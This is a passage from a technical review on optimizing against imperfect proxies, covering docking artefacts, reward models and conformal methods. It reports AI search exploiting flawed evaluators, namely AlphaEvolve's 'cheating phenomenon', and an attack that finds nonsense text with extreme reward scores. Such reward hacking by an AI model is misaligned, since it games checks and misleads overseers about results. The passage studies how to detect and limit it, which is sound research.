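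Chemists usually run a control screen on known molecules before a large search, but Lyu and colleagues point out that these artefacts are too rare to show up in the control screen. By the rule of three, it would need about 300,000 molecules for a 95% chance of including an artefact. The kind of artefact also varies between proteins. For the dopamine D4 receptor, most were molecules bent into strained shapes, so correcting the tautomers would not have helped.

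Large libraries can still give good results because researchers don't have to test the top 100 molecules. In a search of a billion molecules, hundreds of thousands may score well enough to have a good chance of binding. Lyu and colleagues simulated picking 20 molecules from each of five bands, from the top 100 down to rank one million. For large libraries, this reduced the share of artefacts among the picks from 100% to between 25% and 50%. In *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), Wu, Liu and colleagues rescored top molecules with independent methods to identify artefacts. A second method may have flaws too, but an artefact stays at the top only if both methods overrate it.

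### Programs that exploit their evaluators

In mathematics, a computer can often check each result directly. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that an automatic evaluator scores highest. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem.

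One source of trouble was that the evaluator checked a condition at only some points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must be positive and the evaluator checks it at every multiple of 0.1. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at all those points, but it equals −1 halfway between them. An ordinary function that passes is probably positive elsewhere too, but an optimizer may score higher by violating the condition between the points. When an evaluator relied on cheap language models, the search also produced results that exploited their unreliable answers.

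In another case, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that would cover an n × n grid, for any n, with as few rectangles as possible while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. For n = 36, a simple method needs 70 rectangles and the minimum is 45. They scored the programs only on values of n that are perfect squares, such as 25 and 36. One resulting program was optimal for all perfect squares but inconsistent for other values. The individual scores were correct, but they gave no guarantee for grid sizes that weren't tested.

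*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a similar risk. AlphaEvolve sometimes produced a function whose apparently perfect score came from a weak set of tests or a fault in the scoring. The researchers could detect this because a visual display showed what each candidate did.

A stricter check at the end can remove such errors. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for the largest solid object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of small movements, so the team divided the object into cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, compared with an estimated 1.77 for the best earlier candidate.

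*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a similarly careful check of a bound on how fast the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. Each candidate program ran for about five hours in ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers then recalculated the final result with exact fractions and rounded every logarithm in the safe direction.

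When such a check is available, the score that guides the search doesn't have to be the true objective. In a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues could have counted the touching cylinders, but they got better results from a score based on the distances between them, which also rewards near misses. A misleading score wastes time, but an exact final check will still reject any false solution it leads to.

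Checking every candidate can be slow. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) reports that scoring usually takes most of the computing time in such searches. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to speed up their checker, in some cases 10,000-fold. A checker produced by a search may itself be flawed, so it is safest to verify the final candidates with a slower, trusted checker.

### Proxies built on known mechanism

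When true tests are expensive, a proxy based on how the system works may stay accurate further from the data than a learned one. Fannjiang and Listgarten expect a physics-based model to be about equally accurate for all proteins, because it depends little on any particular data set. A learned model may be more accurate than the physics-based one near its training data, then become less accurate further away. They describe an approach that combines the two, using the learned model's uncertainty.

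Engineers can also build partial knowledge into a learned model. Rotating a protein doesn't change its properties, so a model can treat this as a fixed rule. Mutations tend to act mostly independently, with fewer and weaker effects from combinations, but how far this holds varies between properties. Fannjiang and Listgarten therefore recommend encouraging the model to follow this pattern rather than requiring it.

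Bhatt and colleagues' surrogates directly test built-in knowledge. The length of an agent's path through a maze is proportional to its total number of visits to the squares. A surrogate that first predicted the visits to each square had an average error of 97 steps in path length, compared with 152 for one that predicted the length directly. In Mario, the number of jumps also depends on the order of the visits, which the predicted visits don't include. Predicting visits first did not improve the predictions of jumps there.

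The evidence from molecules is more mixed. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compares docking with two learned models on 1,293 high-ranking molecules that a laboratory had tested against a β-lactamase. Of these, 247 were inhibitors. Docking ranked an inhibitor above an inactive molecule in 76.5% of pairs, compared with 68.1% for the learned model Boltz-2 and 60.5% for a confidence score from AlphaFold 3.

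Docking had selected these molecules, so their docking scores covered a narrower range than usual, which should have made the comparison harder for docking. Docking still did better, which is some evidence for a physics-based score. But the result concerns one enzyme, and docking also produced the artefacts at the top of the σ₂ list. A physics-based calculation can still go wrong when it starts from the wrong form of the molecule.

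Frequent true tests are the best supported of the possible reasons for success, because Bhatt and colleagues varied their frequency while keeping the budget fixed. The case for small steps comes mainly from the mathematics of drift. The size of a step is also hard to judge in advance, because it depends on which features of the candidates matter.

### New molecules with familiar features

Make-on-demand molecules look very unfamiliar by one measure. Lyu and colleagues compared 3.1 billion of them with 3.5 million molecules that suppliers had in stock. Of the in-stock molecules, 0.42% were essentially identical to a drug, natural product or metabolite, compared with 0.000022% of the make-on-demand molecules, a share about 19,000 times smaller. Chemists had long thought that such resemblance was a main reason laboratory screens found anything at all.

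The successful molecules from five large docking searches also bore little resemblance to the familiar types. Their similarity to the nearest familiar type was mostly 0.3 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, not much above the value for random pairs. Molecules that worked in the laboratory were no more similar to the familiar types than those that failed.

The new and old libraries differed little in properties such as charge, flexibility and fat solubility. Docking calculates physical fit, so a molecule can be new to chemistry without being unusual for the docking program. The density ratio between the new and old libraries is infinite for nearly every new molecule when computed over whole molecules, but it may be close to 1 when computed over a few physical properties.

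Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest looking for features in which the shift is milder, but such features can leave out what matters, as with the padded answers. A wrong tautomer has the same atoms and the same weight as the right one, so a list of ordinary properties may not show that its docking score is wrong.

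## Can the guarantee be carried over without new labels?

People who run an optimizer often know a lot about the shift it causes. They can draw as many new inputs as they like, and sometimes they can calculate how likely each input was before and after the shift. They lack only the true values of the new inputs, which take time or money to obtain. Several methods do without these values, but the impossibility theorems show that none can always work, so each relies on an assumption that an optimizer may violate.

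### Reweighting the old test cases

The change of measure, e_Q = E_P[w(x) e(x)], also gives a way to estimate the new error, called importance weighting. A developer multiplies the error on each past test case by that case's density ratio and averages the results. Suppose a test of 3,000 answers includes 30 with more than 1,000 words, and the proxy is wrong on 6 of these long answers and 30 of the others. The measured error is 1.2%. If long answers go from 1% to 30% of the output, each long answer gets a weight of 30 and each shorter one a weight of about 0.7. The weighted average is 6.7%, which is a sound estimate of the new error as long as the new long answers are like the old ones.

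Nine-tenths of that estimate comes from 6 errors on 30 answers, so it is much less reliable than an ordinary average over 3,000. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest monitoring the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals n when all weights are the same. In large samples, the average weight approaches 1 and the average squared weight approaches 1 + χ²(Q‖P), so

n_eff ≈ n / (1 + χ²(Q‖P)).

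In the example, the 3,000 cases have an effective sample size of about 316. With best-of-n selection, the effective sample size would be about 360 for n = 16, 60 for n = 100 and 6 for n = 1,000, where the coverage is 500. As a rough guide, Hoeffding's margin for 6 cases is 0.55.

The effective sample size can be much too high when a developer calculates it from the sample, because the inputs with the largest weights are usually missing. For the normal distribution shifted by 3, the true effective sample size of 3,000 cases is less than one, but the formula typically gives about 20. One warning sign is an average weight well below 1. It should be close to 1, but here it would be only about two-thirds.

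### Retraining the proxy with weights

Ackermann and colleagues use weights to refit the proxy itself. They retrain a reward model on the old comparisons, weighting each pair by the product of its two answers' density ratios. If training has made each answer 20,000 times as likely, the pair's weight is 400 million.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the retrained reward model's expected loss on the current model's answers exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

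4W × R + W × C × √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, W the largest weight and C the largest loss on one comparison. R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily reward models of this kind fit random noise. For a fixed W, the bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so enough old comparisons would lead to the best reward model for the new answers. Without weights, even unlimited old comparisons may not lead to that model. But W multiplies every term in the bound. With 100,000 comparisons, losses of at most 1 and 95% confidence, the second term alone exceeds 1 once W passes about 116.

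Ackermann and colleagues tested a much milder version on language models. They retrained the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples and raised each weight to the power 0.001 to reduce noise, which turns a weight of 400 million into 1.02. They also changed the KL penalty to measure drift from the latest language model instead of the original one.

On summaries of Reddit posts, a gold model rated the output of a 1-billion-parameter model above the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after training with the method, compared with 62.9% after standard training. The method also beat standard training with three larger models and on chatbot answers. To find out which changes mattered, Ackermann and colleagues tested them separately on the summaries, with one run each.

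| Training method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, with part of the training state reset | 60.0% |
| Original reward model, new reference for the KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, without any change to the reward model. The remaining 4.2 points are weak evidence for weighting, because separate runs of the main experiment varied by two or three points and the weights were almost equal. The experiment with actions on a plane tests the principle better because it used the full weights. In that experiment, the policy came close to the best possible in three rounds, while standard training stalled.

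Fannjiang and Listgarten had applied the same idea to design in 2020, calling it "autofocusing". Their search keeps a probability distribution over candidates and shifts it towards those with high predictions. After each shift, they refit the proxy to the old measurements, weighted towards the region the search has reached.

Fannjiang and Listgarten tested this on superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. A second model, fitted to 21,263 known materials, provided the critical temperatures they treated as true. They trained the proxy on simulated materials resembling the four-fifths of known materials with the lowest critical temperatures. They then ran six search algorithms with and without autofocusing, raising the weights to the power 0.2 to flatten them. Autofocusing raised the median critical temperature of the top-ranked designs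 in all six, by between 8 and 33 degrees.

It didn't always make the proxy more accurate. With one algorithm, the new designs improved but the proxy's typical error on them rose from 7 to 13 degrees, perhaps because the search had reached less familiar materials. With another, the error fell from about 27,000 degrees to 9,500, which is still far too large. Fannjiang and Listgarten define an "oracle gap", the average difference between the proxy's probability that a design meets the goal and the true probability. Knowing the gap would let us certify the proxy's estimate of success, but they say it isn't clear how to estimate it.

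Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, known density ratios, and past cases wherever the new inputs are. An optimizer makes the last assumption hardest to meet. As it moves away from the past data, the refitted proxy depends on fewer and fewer measurements, and noise in those measurements creates new overestimates for the search to find.

### Ranges instead of single predictions

An average error rate is of limited use to an engineer who wants to know how far off the prediction for one protein might be. Conformal prediction gives her a range for each protein, and 90% of these ranges (or any other share she chooses) contain the true value. In the simplest version, she sets aside 99 measured proteins that weren't used to fit the model and records the model's error on each. If the new protein comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100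 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being at most the 90th smallest recorded error. Her range extends that far above and below the prediction. This works for any model, though a bad model gives wide ranges.

Under covariate shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to correct for this by weighting each recorded error by its protein's density ratio. The calculation also gives the new protein a weight and treats its unknown error as infinite. The engineer then looks for the smallest E for which errors up to E account for at least 90% of the total weight. If the new protein accounts for more than 10%, no finite E is large enough, and the range includes every possible value.

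With 99 cases whose weights average 1, the range becomes infinite when the new protein's density ratio exceeds 11. With 3,000 cases, the limit is about 333. Best-of-100 never reaches that limit because its density ratio is at most 100. With best-of-1,000, about two-thirds of the selected outputs exceed it, and with best-of-10,000, about 97% do. An infinite range is uninformative, but it correctly shows the developer that the past data can't limit the error on that output at the chosen confidence.

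The 90% guarantee is an average over all ranges, including infinite ones, which always contain the true value. If two-thirds of the ranges are infinite, the finite ones could contain the true value only 70% of the time. A developer who discards the infinite ranges therefore cannot assume that the rest are right 90% of the time.

### Ranges for inputs that the model chose

An engineer with 96 measurements can't easily spare some for a held-out set. If she uses them all to fit the model, the design depends on the same data as the range, which is feedback covariate shift. Fannjiang and colleagues handle this by trying out many candidate values for the new protein. For each candidate value y, they:

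1. add the new protein to the data, as if a laboratory had measured it at y
2. leave out each protein in turn, refit the model to the others and record its error on the one left out
3. weight each error by the probability that the design procedure, using that refitted model, would choose the protein left out, divided by the protein's probability under P
4. keep y if the new protein's error is no larger than the weighted 90% limit.

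Their theorem guarantees that the values they keep include the true one with probability at least 90%. It holds for any number of past cases, any kind of model, and any design procedure that doesn't depend on the order of the data. It requires that feedback covariate shift holds and that P can produce every protein the procedure might choose, whatever the measurements had been. Engineers also need to know both distributions to compute the weights. They often do, because laboratories create the original proteins by random mutation with known probabilities, and the engineers choose the formula from which they draw new ones. With 96 measurements and 111 candidate values, the calculation requires fitting the model 10,767 times, although shortcuts for some simple models reduce this to 97.

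Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins that vary at 13 positions, using a dataset in which all 8,192 combinations had been measured in a laboratory. They fitted a linear model to 96, 192 or 384 of these measurements and drew new proteins with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), so a larger λ means stronger selection. In 2,000 trials per setting on blue fluorescence, the ranges were valid and only slightly wider than necessary, containing the true value at most 92.4% of the time. But the ranges widened as λ grew, and many included the brightness of every protein in the collection when λ was 4 with 96 measurements, or 6 with 96 or 192.

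The ranges can help engineers decide when to stop raising λ. For red fluorescence, the average prediction kept rising with λ, so an engineer who looked only at the predictions would have continued. Beyond a λ of 2, however, the lower end of the range exceeded the brightness of a known parent protein less and less often.

A second experiment used a neural network trained on millions of measurements of the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy. With 10,000 held-out cases, almost no ranges were infinite up to a λ of 4, but more than 17% were infinite at a λ of 7. Fannjiang and colleagues concluded that a λ of 4 or 5 gave a reasonable balance between high predictions and certainty.

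These experiments drew proteins at random from a distribution that favours high scores. If an engineer instead always took the highest-scoring of the 8,192 proteins, that protein would have a density ratio of 8,192, and nearly every range would be infinite.

If the density ratios are unknown, the guarantee is weaker. The methods in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) have only an asymptotic guarantee, which holds in the limit of large samples. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) covers a class of reweightings, but the developer must fix the class in advance. If that class contains only reweightings by topic and length, for example, the guarantee may not cover selection by a reward model's score.

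*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2023) uses such ranges to steer a search with several rounds towards regions where the predictions are reliable. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson acknowledge that the guarantee lapses once the search has chosen some of the data, because those cases are no longer independent draws from P.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, closed this gap. Their method treats the cases as known but their order as unknown. The probability that a given case came last is then the total density of the orderings that end with it, divided by the total for all orderings. Weighting the cases by these probabilities gives valid ranges for any data with a joint density. But the calculation sums over every ordering, and ten cases have 3.6 million orderings, while 100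 cases have about 10¹⁵⁸. It also requires the joint density, which people rarely know in full.

The calculation becomes manageable when an optimizer chooses the inputs and the relation between input and value stays fixed. The terms for that relation are the same in every ordering and cancel, leaving only the optimizer's probability of choosing each input. Prinster and colleagues derived practical algorithms for this case, which stayed valid in simulated protein design where existing methods failed. However, each round uses the measured values from earlier rounds, so keeping the guarantee still requires collecting new labels. Later methods, such as conformal policy control, restrict the optimizer.

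### Making new inputs look like old ones

Developers can also train the proxy network to learn features that predict the old labels well and on which old and new inputs look alike. This reduces the past error and the divergence in the 2009 bound, but it may increase λ, the smallest combined error of any single classifier.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which matching the features of past and new inputs fails completely. Past inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are good above −½. New inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are good below 1½. The rule "good between −½ and 1½" is right about all of them. If the network adds 1 to every past input and subtracts 1 from every new one, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and match perfectly, but past inputs are good in the upper half and new inputs in the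 lower half. A classifier that uses this feature and makes no mistakes on past inputs is therefore wrong about every new one.

They also prove a general lower bound:

e_P + e_Q ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))².

The Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when the label distributions of the old and new data differ at least as much as their feature distributions. If 50% of old answers and 90% of new ones are good, and the features have the same distribution in both sets, the error rates on the old and new data add up to at least 7%.

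In this case, simple counting gives a much stronger result. If the features have the same distribution in both sets of answers, a classifier must call the same share of answers good in each. The true shares are 50% and 90%, so its two error rates add up to at least 40%. A successful optimizer creates this situation because its purpose is to make good answers more common.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with handwritten and photographed digits, accuracy on the new images rose within the first ten rounds of alignment and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the old training images kept improving. A developer without labels for the new images would not have known when to stop the alignment.

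Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, apply alignment to reward models. In their method, DIAL, one part of the network learns from labelled comparisons, while another measures how far apart the features of old and new answers are, and training reduces that distance. They tested it on four kinds of shift:

| Labelled data | New data | Without alignment | With DIAL |
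|---|---|---|---|
| English answers | Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Text in formal language | Ordinary internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% |
| Ten safety comparisons | The full data set | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Short fragments of essays | Whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 |

The first three rows show accuracy, and the last shows the rank correlation with human marks. DIAL improved the result in every row, but least where the new task differed most. A reward model trained on labelled essays reached a correlation of 0.855, so DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap to that model.

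Wu and Choudhury also tried it against an optimizer. They trained a language model on 227 questions, some of which only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. After each pass through the questions, they realigned the reward model with the language model's latest answers. The language model learned faster than it did with a fixed reward model when to comply and when to refuse, and it did better on held-out questions. This is encouraging, though the task is small and has only two kinds of correct behaviour.

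Wu and Choudhury's bound limits the new error to the past error plus a multiple of the distance between old and new answers. The bound has no term for how preferences differ, so it also has to assume that people judge nearby answers alike. The alternating odd and even points from the impossibility theorems violate that assumption. Wu and Choudhury also warn that a network may match old and new features through a shortcut without learning the right concept.

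An optimizer creates such shortcuts. If it pads bad answers with filler, feature alignment may match them with the long, good answers in the old data. If the features match perfectly, the distribution of scores must match too, so the average score stays the same even if the answers get better or worse. Such a reward model could still rank the new answers correctly, which may be enough for training, but its average score couldn't be used to monitor progress.

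### Estimating the new error from unlabelled inputs

Some methods try to estimate the proxy's error without changing the proxy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses the model's own confidence. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of past cases, the method finds the confidence level that 10% of past cases fall below. If 25% of new inputs fall below that level, the estimated new error is 25%. Across many shifts in images and text, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

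They also prove that no such method can work for every shift, because the same unlabelled data can fit different error rates. Suppose half of past answers are good, and 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones are long. A proxy that rates long answers as good and short ones as bad is wrong 20% of the time. In the new data, 78% of answers are long. Under covariate shift, an answer of a given length is as likely to be good as before, and the new error is about 22%. But the 78% would also fit if good answers had become more common while 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones were still long. In that case, 80% of the new answers are good and the error is 14%.

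The confidence method assumes that mistakes come with low confidence, and selection by score can reverse this. In the earlier flaw, 1 in 1,000 outputs is worthless but gets the highest score. If the score is used as the measure of confidence, the method sets its threshold at the bottom 0.1% of past scores. Best-of-1,000 almost never returns an output below that threshold, so the estimated error is 0, even though 63% of the returned outputs are worthless.

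In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) look for the worst plausible case instead. They train a second network, the critic, to agree with the proxy on past inputs and disagree with it on new ones. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on new inputs minus the rate on past inputs. If the critic disagrees with the proxy on 3% of past inputs and 28% of new ones, the discrepancy is 25 points. If the proxy's error on past inputs was 2%, its error on new inputs is then at most 27% (2 + 25), before allowing for sampling error.

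This bound assumes that the discrepancy between the proxy and the truth is no larger than the one the critic found. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because the critic, unlike the truth, is trained to disagree with the proxy. Although an optimizer doesn't change the truth, it weakens this argument by selecting inputs that the proxy overrates. This brings the real discrepancy closer to the worst case, so a poorly trained critic is more likely to underestimate it. Critics may well be poorly trained, because developers can't maximise disagreement directly and use a substitute objective instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) argues that existing substitutes can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data.

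### Refusing to predict

A classifier can also reject inputs it has no basis for labelling. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that takes labelled past cases and a batch of unlabelled new inputs, then labels or rejects each new input. The algorithm is guaranteed to make few errors on the batch, even if an adversary who knows everything about it picked the inputs. It is also guaranteed to reject few inputs from P. The main theorem requires the true rule to belong to a known class of limited flexibility.

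For example, suppose answers are good when their length lies between two unknown limits. If past answers of 100 to 600 words were good and those above 900 were bad, the upper limit is between 600 and 900. An adversary could choose every new answer from that gap, where the algorithm can only guess the labels, so it must be able to abstain there. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains that guarantees for arbitrary new inputs require both the option to abstain and access to the unlabelled batch.

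An optimizer can't cause this algorithm to make many errors while the assumption about the true rule holds, but it can cause the algorithm to reject almost everything. If the rejected region has a probability of 1% under P, then by definition of the total variation distance between P and Q, its probability under Q can be as high as 1% plus that distance. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that Goldwasser and colleagues' bounds depend on this distance. For best-of-1,000 the distance is 0.99, so the algorithm could reject every selected output without violating the guarantee.

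The learner in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) makes a single decision for the whole distribution. It tests the labelled past cases and the unlabelled new inputs, and if the test passes, it returns a classifier with a certified error on new inputs. Otherwise it returns nothing. The test must pass when there is no shift, but it may fail whenever there is one. A follow-up, *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024), explains that bounds based on a distance between distributions give no guarantee to a learner with realistic computing time unless it makes strong assumptions about the new distribution. Testable learning does give such a learner a guarantee, but for simple rules such as combinations of straight-line boundaries, which are far simpler than anything a reward model has to learn.

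Such a certificate also applies only to the distribution that supplied the unlabelled inputs. If developers continue training a chatbot after running the test, they have to repeat the test, because the chatbot's later answers come from a different distribution.

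## How far may an optimizer move before new labels are needed?

Developers who have no new labels usually try to keep the optimized model close to the one whose answers they tested. Whether this preserves the guarantee depends on how they measure closeness. Most penalize or limit the KL divergence, which rises only a little when a very rare failure becomes common.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary outputs has a flaw that the proxy rewards, and an optimizer raises the flawed share to half without otherwise changing the mix. The KL divergence is then

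½ log(0.5/0.001) + ½ log(0.5/0.999) ≈ 2.8 nats,

while χ² is about 249. If the flaw starts at 1 in a million, the KL divergence is only 6.2 nats, but χ² is about 250,000.

The table gives the highest share a flaw can reach under each kind of limit. A χ² limit of 48 allows the same share as a KL limit of 1 nat when the flaw starts at 1 in 1,000, but not when it starts rarer.

| Flawed share at the start | Highest share with a KL limit of 1 nat | Highest share with a χ² limit of 48 |
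|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 0.02% |

Under the χ² limit, a flaw's highest possible share is roughly the square root of the product of χ² and its starting share, so showing that the flaw is 100 times rarer cuts that maximum to a tenth. Testing helps much less under the KL limit, where a flaw could still reach a share of 5.9% even if a test had ruled out every flaw more common than 1 in a billion.

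If scores run from 0 to 1 and 5.9% of outputs are flawed, those outputs can inflate the average score by at most 0.059. But many reward models have no maximum score, so even a tiny share of flawed outputs can inflate the average by much more.

### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and show that what a KL penalty guarantees depends on the tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. They first prove that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then some other distribution has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. They also prove that a language model can produce such a distribution.

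The proof uses a high threshold t and raises the chance of exceeding it to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 to 1% adds 15 to the average and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats, while χ² is 100 million, up from 100,000 for the first change. If the tail were light, with a chance of e^(−x) of exceeding x, the same two changes would each add about 10 to the average and produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats. For light tails in general, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average reward.

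If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, a policy can have an enormous proxy reward even when its KL divergence from the starting model is near zero. Its true value, however, can't be much higher than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". Their theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. They think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence.

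If the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. This result depends heavily on independence, which means that an output's true value gives no information about its error. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values have a standard normal distribution. Outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. The proxy is right on average at every true value, yet almost all outputs with extremely high scores are mediocre ones with large positive errors. As the required score rises, their average true value approaches 1, so stricter selection eventually stops helping. (The paper gives the limit as 0, which would support the same conclusion, but among the mediocre outputs, those with a true value near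 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score.)

### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were roughly normally distributed, and so were the smaller model's scores for strings of random tokens. The larger model's scores for 30,000 random strings included an outlier that could have been a sign of a heavy tail.

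Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched for strings with very high scores. A chatbot that wrote the best string they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. It would also move 13 nats from the original chatbot, which would almost never write that string. This is reassuring, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

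Light tails in the proxy's error wouldn't be enough unless the error were also independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this independence fails in practice, which would explain why the gold score declined in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

A later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), mostly agrees about ordinary text, reporting that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But it also describes TOMPA, an attack that searches directly for token patterns and finds nonsense with abnormally high scores. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed in a sample and still have extreme errors that an optimizer can find.

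*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated reward tails for 500 prompts and found that they ranged from light to heavy. But the paper scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and it calls a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. No bounded reward can be heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense, so these estimates don't bear on the theorem.

Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails to test their effect by raising the size of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. They then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the transformed scores. The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so it would not change accuracy on held-out comparisons or the answers that best-of-N picks. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With penalties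 based on Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off.

The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²), so these penalties are much more sensitive to large density ratios than KL is. But Zhang and colleagues gave every penalty the same weight, and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. The higher-order penalties were therefore stronger overall, which may explain part of the difference.

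A limit on χ² certainly rules out the trick in the theorem whenever rewards have a finite variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

increase in average reward ≤ √χ² × standard deviation of ordinary rewards.

With the 1/x³ tail, the standard deviation is 0.87, so raising the average proxy reward by 15 requires a χ² divergence of at least 300. This calculation bounds only the rise in the proxy reward. To bound the gap between the proxy and the true value, developers still need the proxy's root-mean-square error on past data.

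### Pessimism through a χ² penalty

Huang and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm uses a χ² penalty to choose among a language model's answers, without retraining the model. It aims for the distribution with the highest value of

average score − β × ½χ².

Huang and colleagues include the factor of one half in their definition of the divergence, so their figure is half the variance of the density ratio. The solution is

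q(y) = p(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where p and q are an answer's probabilities before and after, r is its score, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1 it never exceeds 1 + 1/β.

In an earlier example, 0.1% of outputs were worthless but scored 1, while all the others correctly scored 0.5. Optimizing with a KL penalty and β at 0.05 raised the worthless share to 96%, whereas a χ² penalty with the same β would have raised it to only 1.1%. The drawback is that the χ² penalty would also hold the top-scoring outputs to 1.1% if they were truly excellent.

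The algorithm draws N answers, scores them and finds the λ at which the ratios max(0, (r − λ)/β) average 1. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its ratio, and returns the first one it accepts. For scores between 0 and 1, N must be somewhat larger than 1/β, which is 20 when β is 0.05. Sampling from the KL solution in the same way can take e^(1/β) answers, about 485 million for the same β.

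For a comparator with coverage C and a past root-mean-square error of ε, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most a constant times

√(C × ε²) + βC + ε²/β.

A large β keeps the algorithm from moving far enough to find good answers, and a small β exposes it to the reward model's errors. The best β is ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal. If C is 4 and ε is 0.01, the best β is 0.005 and the terms sum to 0.06. The corresponding sum for best-of-N, also without its constant and logarithm, was 0.14 at the best N.

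The bound holds for every sufficiently large N, so more computation can't push performance below the guaranteed level. Performance can still decline as N grows if it starts above that level. The developer also has to choose β, and the best value depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown. A β that is a hundred times too small makes the last term a hundred times too large.

The table compares the algorithm's results on school mathematics with the earlier results for best-of-N with 8,192 candidates, for the weakest and strongest of the four reward models. As before, the figures are changes in accuracy as a percentage of single-answer accuracy.

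| Model writing the answers | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

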